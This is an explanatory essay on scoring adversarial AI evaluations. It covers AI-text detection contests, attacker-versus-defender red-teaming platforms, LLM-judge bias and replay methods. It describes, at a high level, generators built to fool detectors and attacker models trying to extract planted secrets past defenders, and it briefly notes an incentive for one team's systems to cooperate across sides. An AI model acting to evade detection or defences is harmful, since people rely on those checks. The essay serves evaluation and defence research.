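# Scoring adversarial evaluations in which both sides keep improving

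## Why these scores depend on the opponent

An adversarial evaluation tests AI systems against other AI systems instead of against a fixed list of questions. On one side, generators produce content or attacks meant to get past the discriminators on the other side, which try to detect or stop them. Discriminators are also called detectors or defenders, depending on the job. In each round, both sides submit systems and the organisers score them against each other. Both sides may then improve their systems before the next round.

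Detecting AI-written text is one such contest. *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which some teams submit detectors and others submit machine-written texts designed to fool them. NIST, the US standards agency, runs a similar programme. Red-teaming, the search for inputs that make a model misbehave, is another such contest. In *GPT-Red* (2026), Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained an attacking model at OpenAI against a varied population of defending models that were learning at the same time. The two fields use different words for much the same arrangement. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes a training method that freezes the attacker while the defender learns, and vice versa. It compares the pair to the generator and discriminator of a generative adversarial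 network, an older technique that trains one network to produce fakes and a second to spot them.

### Scoring a round

A natural score for a match is the detection rate, the share of a generator's outputs that the discriminator flags. This score is not useful alone, because a discriminator that flags everything scores 100%. Organisers therefore fix the false-alarm rate first, by running the discriminator on genuine material (human writing for a text detector, harmless requests for a defender) and setting its threshold so that it wrongly flags, say, 5% of it. They then count how many of the generator's outputs it catches. Training has the same problem, so *Learning to Attack and Defend* includes harmless prompts in the defender's reward to keep the defender from earning a high reward by refusing everything.

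When each side has several systems, the detection rates form a results matrix, with one row per discriminator and one column per generator. The matrix below uses invented systems and results. In each of three rounds, one side submitted a discriminator (D) and the other a generator (G), numbered by round. Each cell gives a detection rate in percent, at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| | G1 | G2 | G3 |
|---|---|---|---|
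| **D1** | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| **D2** | 95 | 80 | 50 |
| **D3** | 70 | 95 | 80 |

After each round the organisers publish a single score, the detection rate of that round's discriminator against that round's generator. These scores lie on the diagonal of the table, and all three are 80, so a reader who follows only the published scores would see no change from round to round. The other six cells come from replay, in which frozen systems from one round run against opponents from other rounds.

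The published scores alone are equally consistent with three histories. Both teams may have entered the same system three times under new names, both may have improved by equal amounts, or both may have got worse by equal amounts. Both can get worse when each side tunes its system to the other's latest quirks and lets older skills lapse.

The opponent's effect on a detection score is easier to calculate in log-odds than in percentages, because a five-point gain means different things at different detection rates. A detector that goes from 50% to 55% still misses nearly half of what it should catch, while one that goes from 94% to 99% cuts its misses from six in a hundred to one. If p is the detection rate written as a fraction, the log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)). With natural logarithms, 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes about 1.39 and 95% becomes about 2.94. On this scale, going from 50% to 55% is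 a gain of 0.20, and going from 94% to 99% is a gain of 1.84.

Now suppose that each discriminator has a strength d and each generator a strength g, and that the log-odds of detection are simply d − g. (That is an assumption about the contest, and a real results matrix may violate it.) The change in the published score between rounds 1 and 2 is then

(d2 − d1) − (g2 − g1).

The discriminator's and generator's improvements affect the score only through their difference, which is zero in the invented contest. Raising or lowering both strengths by the same amount would leave the published score at 1.39, which is 80%. The score therefore gives one equation with two unknowns, and reporting it to more decimal places or measuring it on more texts can't separate the two improvements.

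A score that changes is no easier to interpret. If the discriminator had scored 90% in the second round, it might have improved, the generator might have got worse, or both might have improved, with the discriminator improving more.

### The Red Queen effect

Biologists met this problem first. In 1973 the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen published "A New Evolutionary Law". *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2004) summarises the puzzle he had found in large data sets on extinction: each group of organisms dies out at its own constant rate. If species were adapting to a more or less stable world, useful adaptations should accumulate, and later species should be harder to kill off. Van Valen's explanation was that much of any species' environment consists of other species, which are also adapting, so each advantage wears away as the others respond.

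The biologist Leigh Van Valen named his Red Queen hypothesis after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that it takes "all the running you can do, to keep in the same place". In an adversarial evaluation, the Red Queen effect occurs when both sides improve but the score between them stays the same.

A score against current opponents can be badly misleading. In *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, Simione and Nolfi (2019) evolved populations of simulated predator and prey robots against each other for 150,000 generations. Predators scored between 0 and 1, with higher scores for catching prey faster, and prey scored 1 minus the predators' score. The predators' average score against prey of their own time drifted downwards over the run. From that curve alone, the predators would have seemed to be stagnating or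 getting worse.

Simione and Nolfi tested robots from every 10,000th generation against opponents from earlier and later generations, and found that the predators were improving even though their scores against contemporary prey fell. The final predators scored about 0.25 against prey of their own generation and about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. Their scores against contemporaries fell because the prey had become harder to catch. The final prey scored about 0.75 against contemporary predators and about 0.9 against predators from generation 10,000.

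However, two populations that keep adapting to each other do not necessarily improve. The algorithm behind these results regularly tested the robots against other opponents and filtered out those that did well only against the ones they had just evolved against. When Simione and Nolfi ran the experiment for 150,000 generations without this filter, late robots did not do significantly better against ancient opponents than against recent ones, so by that test they had not improved.

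The robots have small neural networks and a simple task, so their results don't show how fast text detectors or red-teaming models improve. The ambiguity in the score still applies to those systems, because it comes from how the score is calculated. A score of 80% measures how D2 did against G2, but the trend from one round to the next has no fixed meaning. Cartlidge and Bullock call plots of scores against contemporary opponents "effectively meaningless", which is too harsh for a single round.

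In the text-detection contest's first year, 2024, for example, every set of machine-written texts fooled some detectors some of the time, but no generator consistently fooled the better ones. Bevendorff and colleagues report that in 2025 several sets fooled detectors better than chance would. They call this a considerable improvement and attribute it to more directed experimentation by the teams, such as deliberately adding human-like irregularities to their texts.

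That may well be right, but the 2025 figures are averages over the detectors that teams entered that year, and the detectors' task had also changed. In 2024 a detector received two texts, one human and one machine-written, and had to pick out the human one. In 2025 it received a single text and had to decide whether a human or a machine wrote it. The organisers rank the single-text version as harder, since a detector can no longer compare two texts and judge which looks more mechanical. The generators improved, the detectors changed and the task became harder all at once, so the headline comparison cannot show how much each contributed. The test could also change again in 2026. PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026), the official page for that year's task, lists new models and unknown obfuscations among possible surprises in the test set.

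### Three questions about the same contest

People want to know at least three things from such a contest: who is ahead now, who has improved, and how capable a system is outside the contest. They often use one score to answer all three questions, but evidence that answers one can be useless for another.

Somebody choosing a detector this month needs to know which one is ahead now, and matches between current systems are enough to show that. The matches need not include last year's opponents, because the detector will not face them. When there are many competitors, organisers often combine the results into one rating per competitor, commonly an Elo-type rating like those used in chess, where the difference between two ratings is proportional to the predicted log-odds of one competitor beating the other.

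Sometimes competitors can't be consistently ranked from strongest to weakest. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, so every ranking of the three moves contradicts at least one result. A pattern of results that doesn't fit any single ranking is called intransitivity.

Measuring whether one side has improved between two points in time requires scoring it against the same opponent at both. Bader-Natal and Pollack's *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution* states that, in a table that sets one population's generations against another's, two entries are comparable only if one of the two sides is the same in both. Neighbouring entries on the diagonal are not comparable, because both sides change from one to the next.

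In the 2025 text-detection results, one team entered two versions of a generator built on the model Claude Sonnet 3.5, and both faced the same detectors. On average, the detectors missed 27.6% of the texts from one version and 62.5% of the texts from the other, labelled "v2". Because the detectors were the same, the difference can be attributed to the generator, at least for those detectors and that small set of texts (each entry covered about two dozen topics).

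Even sound evidence that a system has improved in a contest doesn't show how capable it is outside that contest. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon describe an earlier robot experiment by Nolfi and Floreano that illustrates this. In one version, each new generation of predators and prey faced only the latest opposing champion. In the other, it also faced all the previous champions. The robots trained against all the champions were significantly better at outperforming their own ancestors, but in some circumstances they lost to robots trained against only the latest one.

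Similarly, in *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a current language model write and revise programs for Core War, a game in which small programs share a simulated computer and try to crash one another. The model first worked against each of 294 human-written programs separately. Together, the resulting specialists beat or tied 96.3% of the human-written programs, but a single specialist beat or tied only 27.9% on average. A specialist's high score against the opponent it had trained on poorly predicted how it would do against another.

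Kumar and colleagues then ran the Core War contest in rounds, evolving each new program to beat its predecessors. A program's score in the contest depends on which predecessors it meets, so they separately measured what they call generality, the share of 317 human-written programs that it beats or ties. Average generality rose over the rounds. This improvement could be established only because the human-written programs stayed the same throughout, unlike the opponents in the contest. Generality still depends on which human-written programs are used, and it measures strength only at Core War.

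## Deciding what counts as a win in one match

Each cell of a results matrix comes from one match, and the organisers must choose how to turn that match into a number. *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes NIST's pilot contest, in which generators summarised news articles and discriminators tried to tell those summaries from human-written ones. Each discriminator scored every summary from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to those it rated more likely to be machine-written. There are several standard ways to grade such scores, and they can produce opposite winners for the same match.

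### Three ways to grade a detector

The pilot's main measure was AUC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. If every machine-written text is paired with every human text, AUC is the share of pairs in which the machine-written text gets the higher score, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

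The detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate comes from a single point on that curve. The pilot fixed the false-alarm rate at 10%, while the invented contest uses 5%. Allowing more false alarms can only raise the detection rate, so organisers should not compare detection rates measured at different false-alarm rates.

The Brier score treats each score as a probability and measures how far it was from the truth. If p is the score that the detector gave a text, then

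BrierT = the average of (p − 1)² over the machine-written texts,

BrierN = the average of p² over the human texts,

Brier = λ × BrierT + (1 − λ) × BrierN,

where λ is the assumed share of machine-written texts, usually set to one half. Lower is better for the detector, and a detector that always answers 0.5 gets 0.25.

All three can mislead. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A detector that gives every human text 0.90 and every machine-written text 0.91 has a perfect AUC of 1, but anyone who flags texts scoring above 0.5 will flag all the human ones. (Its BrierN of 0.81 would reveal the problem.)

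AUC also gives weight to false-alarm rates that nobody would accept. Suppose detector X scores half of the machine-written texts above every human text and can't tell the other half from human writing. Detector Y scores half of the human texts below every machine-written text and can't tell the other half from machine writing. Both have an AUC of 0.75. At a 5% false-alarm rate, X catches 52.5% of the machine-written texts and Y catches 10%.

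Fixing the false-alarm rate avoids this, but the threshold then depends on a sample of genuine texts, which may be small. The pilot's first test set had 40 human summaries, so a 10% false-alarm rate meant flagging four of them. Even the 180 human summaries in the last test set are too few for a 1% limit, because the threshold would depend on about two of them.

BrierT is the easiest of these numbers to misread because it ignores human texts. One pilot detector gave every summary a score at or near zero, whether it came from a human or GPT-3.5. Its BrierT was 1.0000, the worst possible, and its AUC was 0.48. The generator needed no skill to get that result, since the detector would have labeled almost any text as human.

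### A detector with its scores reversed

The strangest result in the pilot is an AUC of 0.0083 with a BrierT of 0.9999. Iyer and colleagues list this match among those in which a generator did well. The BrierT means that the detector was almost certain the machine-written summaries were human. The AUC shows that it nearly always gave the human summaries even higher scores.

That generator had entered 10 summaries, and the test set had 180 human ones, which makes 1,800 pairs. An AUC of 0.0083 means that the machine-written summary got the higher score in about 15 of them. The detector had separated the two classes almost perfectly, but it gave the higher scores to the human summaries. Subtracting each of its scores from 1 would have given it an AUC of 0.9917.

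At a 5% false-alarm rate, the same detector caught none of the ten machine-written summaries. To be caught, a summary had to score higher than at least 171 of the 180 human-written ones, but in all the pairings of a machine-written summary with a human-written one, the machine-written summary scored higher only about 15 times. If the scores had been reversed, and barring ties, the detector would have caught at least nine of the ten.

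The generator beat the detector as submitted, and a user who trusted that detector would have been fooled. But the generator's summaries were easy to tell from human writing, and anyone who noticed the reversal could have caught nearly all of them. The published figures don't show whether the reversal came from a mistake in the submission or from a cue that pointed the wrong way on these summaries. They also omit BrierN for this match, so a reader can't tell whether the human summaries scored 0.9 or only slightly above zero.

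Organisers can check for reversed detector scores before they publish. A random guesser catches 5% of machine-written texts at a 5% false-alarm rate, so a detection rate well below the false-alarm rate suggests a reversal. The 27 pilot matches listed with an AUC of at most 0.5 and a BrierT of at least 0.99 involve only ten detector submissions, which is another reason to inspect the detectors before crediting the generators.

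### Genuine material in every match

Including real samples in a match keeps the discriminator from winning by flagging everything as fake. Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) did this in an early system for rating image generators, described in *Skill Rating for Generative Models*. In each match, the discriminator judged one batch of generated images and one batch of real ones, and every mistake on either batch counted as a win for the generator.

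Under that rule, a discriminator that calls every image fake catches all the generated ones but misjudges all the real ones, so with equal numbers of each, the generator wins half the time, the same as against random guessing. In the invented contest, D1 misses 20% of G1's texts and wrongly flags 5% of human texts, so G1's win rate would be 12.5% with equal numbers of each.

Small details of the rule can matter. Olsson and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 and counted a score of exactly 0.5 as a mistake on both real and generated images. A discriminator that always answered 0.5 would therefore lose every time, although its AUC would be 0.5. They also scored images one at a time, so a generator could do well by producing near-copies of one convincing image. To fix that, they suggested judging whole batches.

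### Two definitions of success for a generator

In the pilot, a generator could aim to produce text indistinguishable from human writing, which would give an AUC near 0.5. It could also aim to mislead detectors into rating its text as more human than real human writing, which would give an AUC below 0.5 and a BrierT near 1.

In its February plan for the next text contest, NIST (2026) prefers generators whose text is indistinguishable from human writing. A successful generator now has an AUC close to 0.5 and an overall Brier score close to 0.25. NIST calls an extreme reversal "an artifact of over-deception", so the generator with the AUC of 0.0083 did badly by this standard.

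A good argument for the change is that a detector can catch text because it looks more human than human writing does. But the pilot's other goal matters to anyone who wants to know whether a generator can get past current detectors, because those detectors won't reverse their scores halfway through.

The choice also changes the kind of game the two sides are playing. In a zero-sum game, one side gains what the other loses. Suppose the discriminator's payoff is the AUC. If the generator wants to mislead detectors, its payoff can be 1 − AUC, and the two payoffs always add up to 1. A constant total has the same effect as a total of zero. If the generator wants an AUC near 0.5, its payoff can be 1 − 2|AUC − 0.5|. These formulas are illustrations and do not come from NIST.

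| AUC | Discriminator's payoff | Generator's payoff, if it aims to mislead | Generator's payoff, if it aims for 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

When AUC rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the discriminator gains 0.2. A generator that aims to mislead loses 0.2, but one that aims for an AUC of 0.5 gains 0.4. This second generator and the discriminator both benefit from a higher AUC until it reaches 0.5, and their interests conflict only above that.

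This is a problem for any rating method that treats one side's gain as the other's loss, because an Elo-type rating computed from AUC would lower the generator's rating for a change that the contest's own rules count as an improvement. It also gives a team that enters both sides a reason to make its systems cooperate. The pilot's analysis left out matches between a team's own generator and discriminator. The simplest solution is to compute ratings from a zero-sum result, such as the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, and publish AUC's distance from 0.5 separately.

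The plan explains its Brier target inconsistently. It first describes 0.25 as total uncertainty, since a detector that answers 0.5 for every text gets exactly that score. It then says that a generator's Brier score near 0.25 reflects a detector that is "confidently misled", but by the plan's own account a confidently wrong detector scores above 0.25. The wording may be left over from NIST (2025), an earlier version of the plan, which accepted any AUC of at most 0.5 and any Brier score of at least 0.25, and described the detector as "guessing or confidently misled".

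A detector can get a Brier score near 0.25 without being uncertain. One that answers only 0 or 1 and misclassifies a quarter of each class gets exactly 0.25, with a respectable AUC of 0.75.

Conversely, a detector may be unable to tell a generator's summaries from human writing, and the generator can still miss the Brier target. One detector in the pilot had an AUC of 0.9972 against seven generator entries and a BrierN of 0.0056. Against four other entries, its AUC was 0.4972 and its BrierT was 1.0000. These numbers fit a detector that was confidently wrong about one human summary in 180 and gave scores near zero to the other human summaries and to everything from those four entries, so it treated the two groups almost exactly alike. With λ at one half, its overall Brier score against those four entries is about 0.50, twice the target.

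In the new contest, discriminators also predict what share of the public would believe a text. The February plan again creates an odd incentive, because it counts low predictions for misleading texts as a success. A discriminator that correctly predicts that many people will believe a falsehood therefore does worse than one that wrongly predicts few will. The 2025 version instead checked the predictions against people's actual beliefs, which seems the better test.

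It is too early to say how these rules will work in practice. The February plan scheduled the two scored phases for July to October 2026. NIST later moved the dry run to September and October and left the dates of both phases undecided, according to its *GenAI* page for the text contest. NIST uses the older definition of a successful generator on that page and promises to finalise the plan after talking to participants. The programme's main page lists an October 2026 launch date and no results from the contest, and NIST promises there that dry-run submissions will be available soon.

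### What stopped the attack

Contests between attackers and defenders often involve a third system, the target model that the defender protects. An attack can fail because the defender stopped it, because the target refused, or because the attack was weak. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *ACEA*, describe a platform that tries to separate these causes. A round runs as follows:

1. The attacker sends a message intended for the target.
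2. The defender blocks the message or lets it through, and may rewrite it first.
3. The target writes one reply. If the defender blocked the message, the platform still generates a reply to the original but doesn't deliver it.
4. If the message got through, the defender may filter the reply before delivery.
5. A judge, itself a language model, scores both the target's raw reply and what the user would have received.

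The undelivered reply shows how strong a blocked attack was. Without it, a weak attack and a dangerous one would look the same whenever the defender blocked both. The measurement is hypothetical, since no user received the reply, and Shen and colleagues warn that it may overstate the risk in a deployed system. This measurement is also unavailable when the defender rewrites a message, because the target then sees only the new version.

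The platform also records how each round ended: the defender blocked the message, the defender changed the reply, the target refused unaided, or the attack succeeded. It computes two rates from this record. The defence rate is the share of rounds in which the attacker obtained nothing. The attributed defence rate counts only the rounds in which the defender blocked the message or changed the reply.

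In one run of thirty rounds, a deliberately minimal defender had a defence rate of 1.000 but an attributed defence rate of 0.000, because it blocked nothing and the target refused all thirty times by itself. A second run with a different target gave the same result. Another defender blocked all six attacks it faced, so both its rates were 1.000.

The choice of target can affect the attack success rate more than the choice of defender. With the same attacker and the weakest defender, the rate was 0.000 for one target and 0.700 for another. Organisers who want to compare defenders therefore need to use the same target for all of them, and it must be permissive enough for some attacks to succeed.

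Neither defence rate accounts for false alarms. Each round begins with an attack, so a defender that blocked every message would score 1.000 on both. A fair match would also include harmless requests.

The platform grades each attack as a success, a partial success or a failure. An attack succeeds if it achieves the attacker's declared objective, and partly succeeds if it misses that objective but the target discloses other confidential material. An earlier version used two yes-or-no results and handled partial cases so inconsistently that the two sides' scores in one thirty-round contest added up to 27 instead of 30.

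### Errors by the judge

The organisers of a text-detection contest know who wrote each text, but in red-teaming a judge, often a language model, has to decide whether an attack worked. The ACEA platform reduces the need for judgement by planting invented secrets in the target. A real leak reproduces one of these secrets, which distinguishes it from a made-up answer that only looks like a secret. Where the organisers can specify such evidence in advance, a simple text match decides the outcome, and the judge handles the other cases.

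An imperfect judge usually biases the result, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) sets out. Let θ be the true success rate of the attacks, q₁ the share of real successes that the judge recognises and q₀ the share of failures that it recognises. The judge will then report a success rate of

θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Suppose that 10% of attacks succeed and the judge correctly labels 90% of successes and 90% of failures. The reported success rate will be 18%. If another defender is equally strong but words its refusals in a way that lowers q₀, the judge's accuracy on failed attacks, to 80%, the reported rate against it will be 27%, because the judge counts more of the failed attacks as successes.

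*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) reverses the equation to recover the true rate. If r is the reported rate, the estimate is (r + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1), which turns both 18% and 27% back into 10%. But the organisers must estimate q₀ and q₁ from human-labelled outcomes, and the correction magnifies any error when the judge is poor. If both values are 0.6, the denominator is 0.2, so a 5-point error in the reported rate becomes a 25-point error in the estimate.

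This can make the correction useless. In tests on comparisons between pairs of models, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that the correction's confidence intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. Prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of human labels to correct the judge's average, gave intervals 0.35 to 0.44 wide, still too wide to separate most competitors.

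In a contest with several rounds, a judge's measured accuracy in round 1 may not hold in round 2, even if the judge stays the same, because the attacks and defenders change every round. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges that had done well on ordinary data became unreliable when the attacks, the models or the type of harm changed. Organisers should have people label a fresh sample each round. They should also report the judge's accuracy separately for each target and attack method, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) advises.

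### Budgets and reruns

A match result also depends on how many attempts each side gets. If an attack works 5% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker with twenty attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The rules therefore need to fix the number of attempts and the computing power for each side, and specify whether a win means one success or a high average.

The number of entries needs a limit too. In the pilot's last discriminator round, one team made 92 of the 161 submissions and another made one. A team that enters 92 versions and cites its best score benefits from luck as well as skill. The 2025 version of the new contest's plan included a weekly cap on submissions and limits on processors and memory. Under the 2026 version, participants will learn the maximum number of submissions at the start.

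In the pilot, teams sent NIST their systems' outputs but not the systems themselves, so NIST could not run an old discriminator on a later generator's summaries without help from the discriminator's team. The new plan makes such replays practical. It requires generator and discriminator teams to submit a Docker image, a package that contains a program and everything it needs to run. NIST will run these packages on its own servers, using test data that participants haven't seen and with no network access by default. The same input must produce the same output wherever possible.

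Systems that call approved commercial models over a network are an exception. If the company changes or withdraws such a model, the package may no longer behave as it did in the original match. Organisers need to record the exact model version, which is easy to neglect. The ACEA platform did not record which model was the target in each run, so Shen and colleagues had to work it out from the timing of requests in a log.

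Even an identical setup can give different results when the systems involve chance. Three thirty-round runs of the same attacker, defender and target on that platform gave attack success rates of 0.200, 0.000 and 0.200. If every round were an independent trial at the average rate of 13.3%, only about 1.4% of runs would have no successes. The rounds within a run may well be related, since the attacker receives hints based on earlier rounds, so repeating the whole run is a better check than adding more rounds to it.

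## Finding out who improved between rounds

The organisers of NIST's pilot contest for AI-written text concluded that the discriminators had improved from round to round, which makes the pilot a useful example of what such a claim requires. The contest ran from April 2024 to January 2025. Generators had to summarise about 25 news articles per topic in at most 250 words, and discriminators scored the summaries without seeing the articles.

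The pilot had two generator rounds and three discriminator rounds. For the first discriminator round, NIST produced all the machine-written summaries itself, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It added summaries from the first generator round to the test in the second discriminator round, and summaries from the second generator round in the third. In all, NIST received 48 valid submissions from six generator teams and 348 from eleven discriminator teams.

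To judge progress, Iyer and colleagues pooled the AUC values of all the discriminator submissions in each round. The third round had the largest share of values close to 1, the score of a perfect detector, and the first round had the smallest. Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that the test sets differed but take the pattern as a sign that discriminators generally improved.

Lee and Iyer (2025) had already reported the same trend as a win rate in *NIST GenAI (pilot) Text-to-Text Evaluation Results*. By their rule, a detector wins a match if its AUC is above 0.5 and its BrierT (its error on machine-written texts) is below 0.25. The win rate rose from 52% to 56% to 76%.

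| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries in the test set | 104 | 530 | 1,683 |
| Human-written summaries among them | 40 | 100 | 180 |
| Discriminator teams | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| Discriminator submissions | 50 | 137 | 161 |
| Submissions from the three teams that entered most | 23 | 126 | 150 |
| Detector win rate | 52% | 56% | 76% |

The 161 submissions in round 3 include one from NIST, which ran a baseline detector of its own.

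### What else changed in the pilot

Pooling gives every submission equal weight, so a team that enters 92 versions counts 92 times. The same three teams made 46% of the submissions in round 1 and more than 90% in each later round. A change like this in who submits can alone move the pooled distribution. Suppose one team's detectors all have an AUC of 0.95 and another's all have 0.70. If each team enters ten versions in the first round, half of the pooled values are above 0.9. If the stronger team enters forty in the next round and the other again enters ten, the share rises to 80%, although no detector has changed.

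Five of the eleven discriminator teams left before the last round. Losing the weakest teams would have raised the average, but the published results don't suggest that these five were the weakest. In round 1, two of them had entered detectors with AUCs of 0.985 and 0.987 against GPT-4's summaries, and a third had entered one with an AUC of 0.478.

The opponents changed even more than the teams did. One generator team made at least 17 of the 21 submissions in the second generator round, and its entries from all rounds made up more than half of the machine-written summaries in the last test set. If its summaries were easy to catch, the detectors' results would have improved for that reason alone. The match results that Iyer and colleagues list hint at this. The team's second-round entries appear in about half of the near-perfect detections, but in only 5 of the 27 matches listed as successes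 for a generator. This evidence is weak because a few detectors dominate both lists.

Another weakness of the win rate is that its rule ignores a detector's scores for human texts except for their order. A team could lower its BrierT without changing its AUC by raising all its scores, including those for human texts. This would turn some of its losses into wins, although the detector would be no better at telling the two kinds of text apart.

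Lee and Iyer also warn that some submissions did not look like real attempts. One gave every summary a score of 1. Its AUC is exactly 0.5, so it loses every match under their rule, and several such entries would pull a round's win rate below that of its serious detectors. They say organisers will have to remove these submissions before drawing inferences, and they call their own figures descriptive statistics.

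The discriminators may well have improved, since the teams had months to work and got a score for each submission. But the pooled figures would look much the same if the discriminators had stayed as they were and the mix of teams and generators had shifted in their favour.

### A fairer comparison from the same results

NIST already has the data for a better test of which teams improved. Lee and Iyer's breakdown shows that each test set contains all of the previous one, so the 104 summaries from round 1 appeared in all three rounds. Six teams scored them every time. Comparing each team's results on those summaries across rounds would hold the texts, the generators and the teams constant.

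The comparison needs one submission per team per round, chosen by a rule the organisers fix in advance, such as the team's last entry or its median score. The best score would be a poor choice, because one of the six teams entered 8 versions in round 1 and 92 in round 3.

Repeated exposure to the same texts is a more serious problem. NIST did not give the teams the correct labels, but its platform automatically returned a score for each submission. With 64 machine-written and 40 human summaries, moving one machine-written summary from the bottom of a detector's ranking to the top raises the AUC by 1/64, or about 0.016. Moving a human summary the same way lowers it by 1/40, or 0.025. A team could therefore work out the label of any summary by comparing the scores of two submissions.

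Exposure can matter even when a team does nothing so deliberate. A team that tries 47 versions of its detector and develops the one with the best score is already fitting the detector to that test set, and the next test set includes the old summaries. A gain on the 104 summaries may therefore not extend to other summaries.

Fresh texts from the same generators would help separate the two. NIST added new GPT-4 summaries in each round: 40 on ten topics in round 1, 60 on fifteen new topics in round 2, and 80 on twenty more in round 3. It also added GPT-3.5 and human summaries on new topics. Scoring each round's detectors only on the summaries new in that round would keep the generators the same and remove the repeated exposure. The topics would differ, and some may be harder than others. But if the six teams improved on both the old and new texts, neither exposure nor an easier mix of generators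 could explain the whole gain.

The pilot also makes it possible to compare generators between rounds. Three generator teams entered both rounds, and their second-round entries covered all ten topics from the first. The discriminators in round 3 scored both sets of summaries. If they caught fewer of a team's new summaries than of its old ones on those ten topics, the team's generator had got better at evading them. However, the discriminator teams had already seen the old summaries in round 2, and that exposure would make the new ones look harder to catch.

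Iyer and colleagues write that one could track individual submissions or topics, and they leave that analysis to a later publication.

### Replay, step by step

Because the test sets accumulate, the pilot has results for later discriminators against earlier generators. It has none for earlier discriminators against later generators, because NIST never received the discriminators themselves. Filling in those missing matches requires replay, which works as follows:

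1. After each round, freeze every submission, including its thresholds, its prompts and the exact version of any outside model it uses.
2. Choose one sample of genuine texts and set every discriminator's threshold on it, so that all of them have the same false-alarm rate.
3. Run every discriminator against every generator, using the same topics throughout.
4. Repeat the matches in which either system behaves randomly, and record how much the results vary.
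5. Read down each column to compare discriminators and along each row to compare generators.

With one system per side, n rounds need n² matches, and the nth round adds 2n − 1. A three-round contest needs only nine matches. A contest the size of the pilot would need more than 16,000, so organisers might limit replay to one submission per team.

The table below repeats the full results matrix from the invented contest introduced earlier, with averages added. Each cell gives the detection rate in percent.

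| | G1 | G2 | G3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **D1** | 80 | 50 | 30 | 53 |
| **D2** | 95 | 80 | 50 | 75 |
| **D3** | 70 | 95 | 80 | 82 |
| **Mean** | 82 | 75 | 53 | |

The published score was 80 in every round, but the row means rise from 53 to 75 to 82, so on average the discriminators got better at catching these three generators. The column means fall from 82 to 75 to 53, so on average the generators got better at evading these three discriminators. The published scores alone could also have meant that the teams entered the same systems three times or that both sides got worse, but the means rule out these two possibilities.

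However, averages can hide losses against particular generators. D2 catches more texts than D1 from every generator, so its improvement is clear without an average. D3 catches more texts than D2 from the newer generators, G2 and G3, but its detection rate against G1, the oldest, is 70%, down from D2's 95%. Anyone who still expects texts like G1's would be better off with D2, or with both detectors.

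The mean also depends on which opponents are included. If the organisers had replayed D3 against only G1 and G2, its average would have been 82.5%, compared with 87.5% for D2, and they would have concluded that the discriminators had got worse.

### Dividing the credit

Replay can also show that the score stayed the same between rounds 1 and 2 because two changes cancelled out. D1's detection rate against G1 is 80%. Replacing D1 with D2 raises the rate to 95%, a gain of 1.56 in log-odds for the detector. Replacing G1 with G2 then returns it to 80%, so the generator's gain is also 1.56.

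Reversing the order of the replacements changes the answer. If G2 replaces G1 first, the detection rate falls from 80% to 50%, and replacing D1 with D2 then raises it back to 80%. Each side now gains 1.39 in log-odds. The order would make no difference if log-odds were exactly the discriminator's strength minus the generator's. Here each side's measured gain depends slightly on its opponent, so a report should give the gains from both orders or their average.

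The 0.17 difference between 1.56 and 1.39 may be noise. With 100 independent texts per cell, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.6, more than three times the difference itself. Each cell would need about 5,000 texts to make a difference of 0.17 clearly distinguishable from noise.

Other comparisons in the table differ by much more than that:

| Change in log-odds of detection | Against G1 | Against G2 | Against G3 |
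|---|---|---|---|
| From D1 to D2 | +1.56 | +1.39 | +0.85 |
| From D2 to D3 | −2.10 | +1.56 | +1.39 |

D2 still outperforms D1 against G3, but by a smaller margin. D3's row includes a large loss, about four standard errors with 100 texts per cell, so no single number can properly summarize how much D3 improved.

### Historical and global progress

Researchers who evolve competing robots and programs have drawn tables like these since the 1990s and read them in several ways. Simione and Nolfi distinguish three kinds of progress. Local progress means getting better against current opponents, historical progress against past opponents, and global progress against all possible opponents. No finite set of matches can establish global progress, so researchers test for it with a sample of unfamiliar opponents.

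A CIAO plot (short for "current individual versus ancestral opponents"), which Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller introduced in 1995, shows how each generation performs against all the opposing generations that came before it. For the discriminators in the invented contest, those results are in the cells on and below the diagonal, which the NIST pilot's growing test sets also fill in.

A master tournament, which Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano used in the late 1990s, adds opponents from later generations to fill in the other half of the table. The older system has never faced these opponents, so the matches give some evidence about global progress. The full table of nine cells is a master tournament for the invented contest.

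Simione and Nolfi replayed their predators and prey in a master tournament covering 150,000 generations. They found historical progress up to generation 130,000 for predators and 140,000 for prey, and global progress up to generation 80,000 for predators and 120,000 for prey. The two kinds of progress are based on different comparisons, and the figures for global progress are more convincing.

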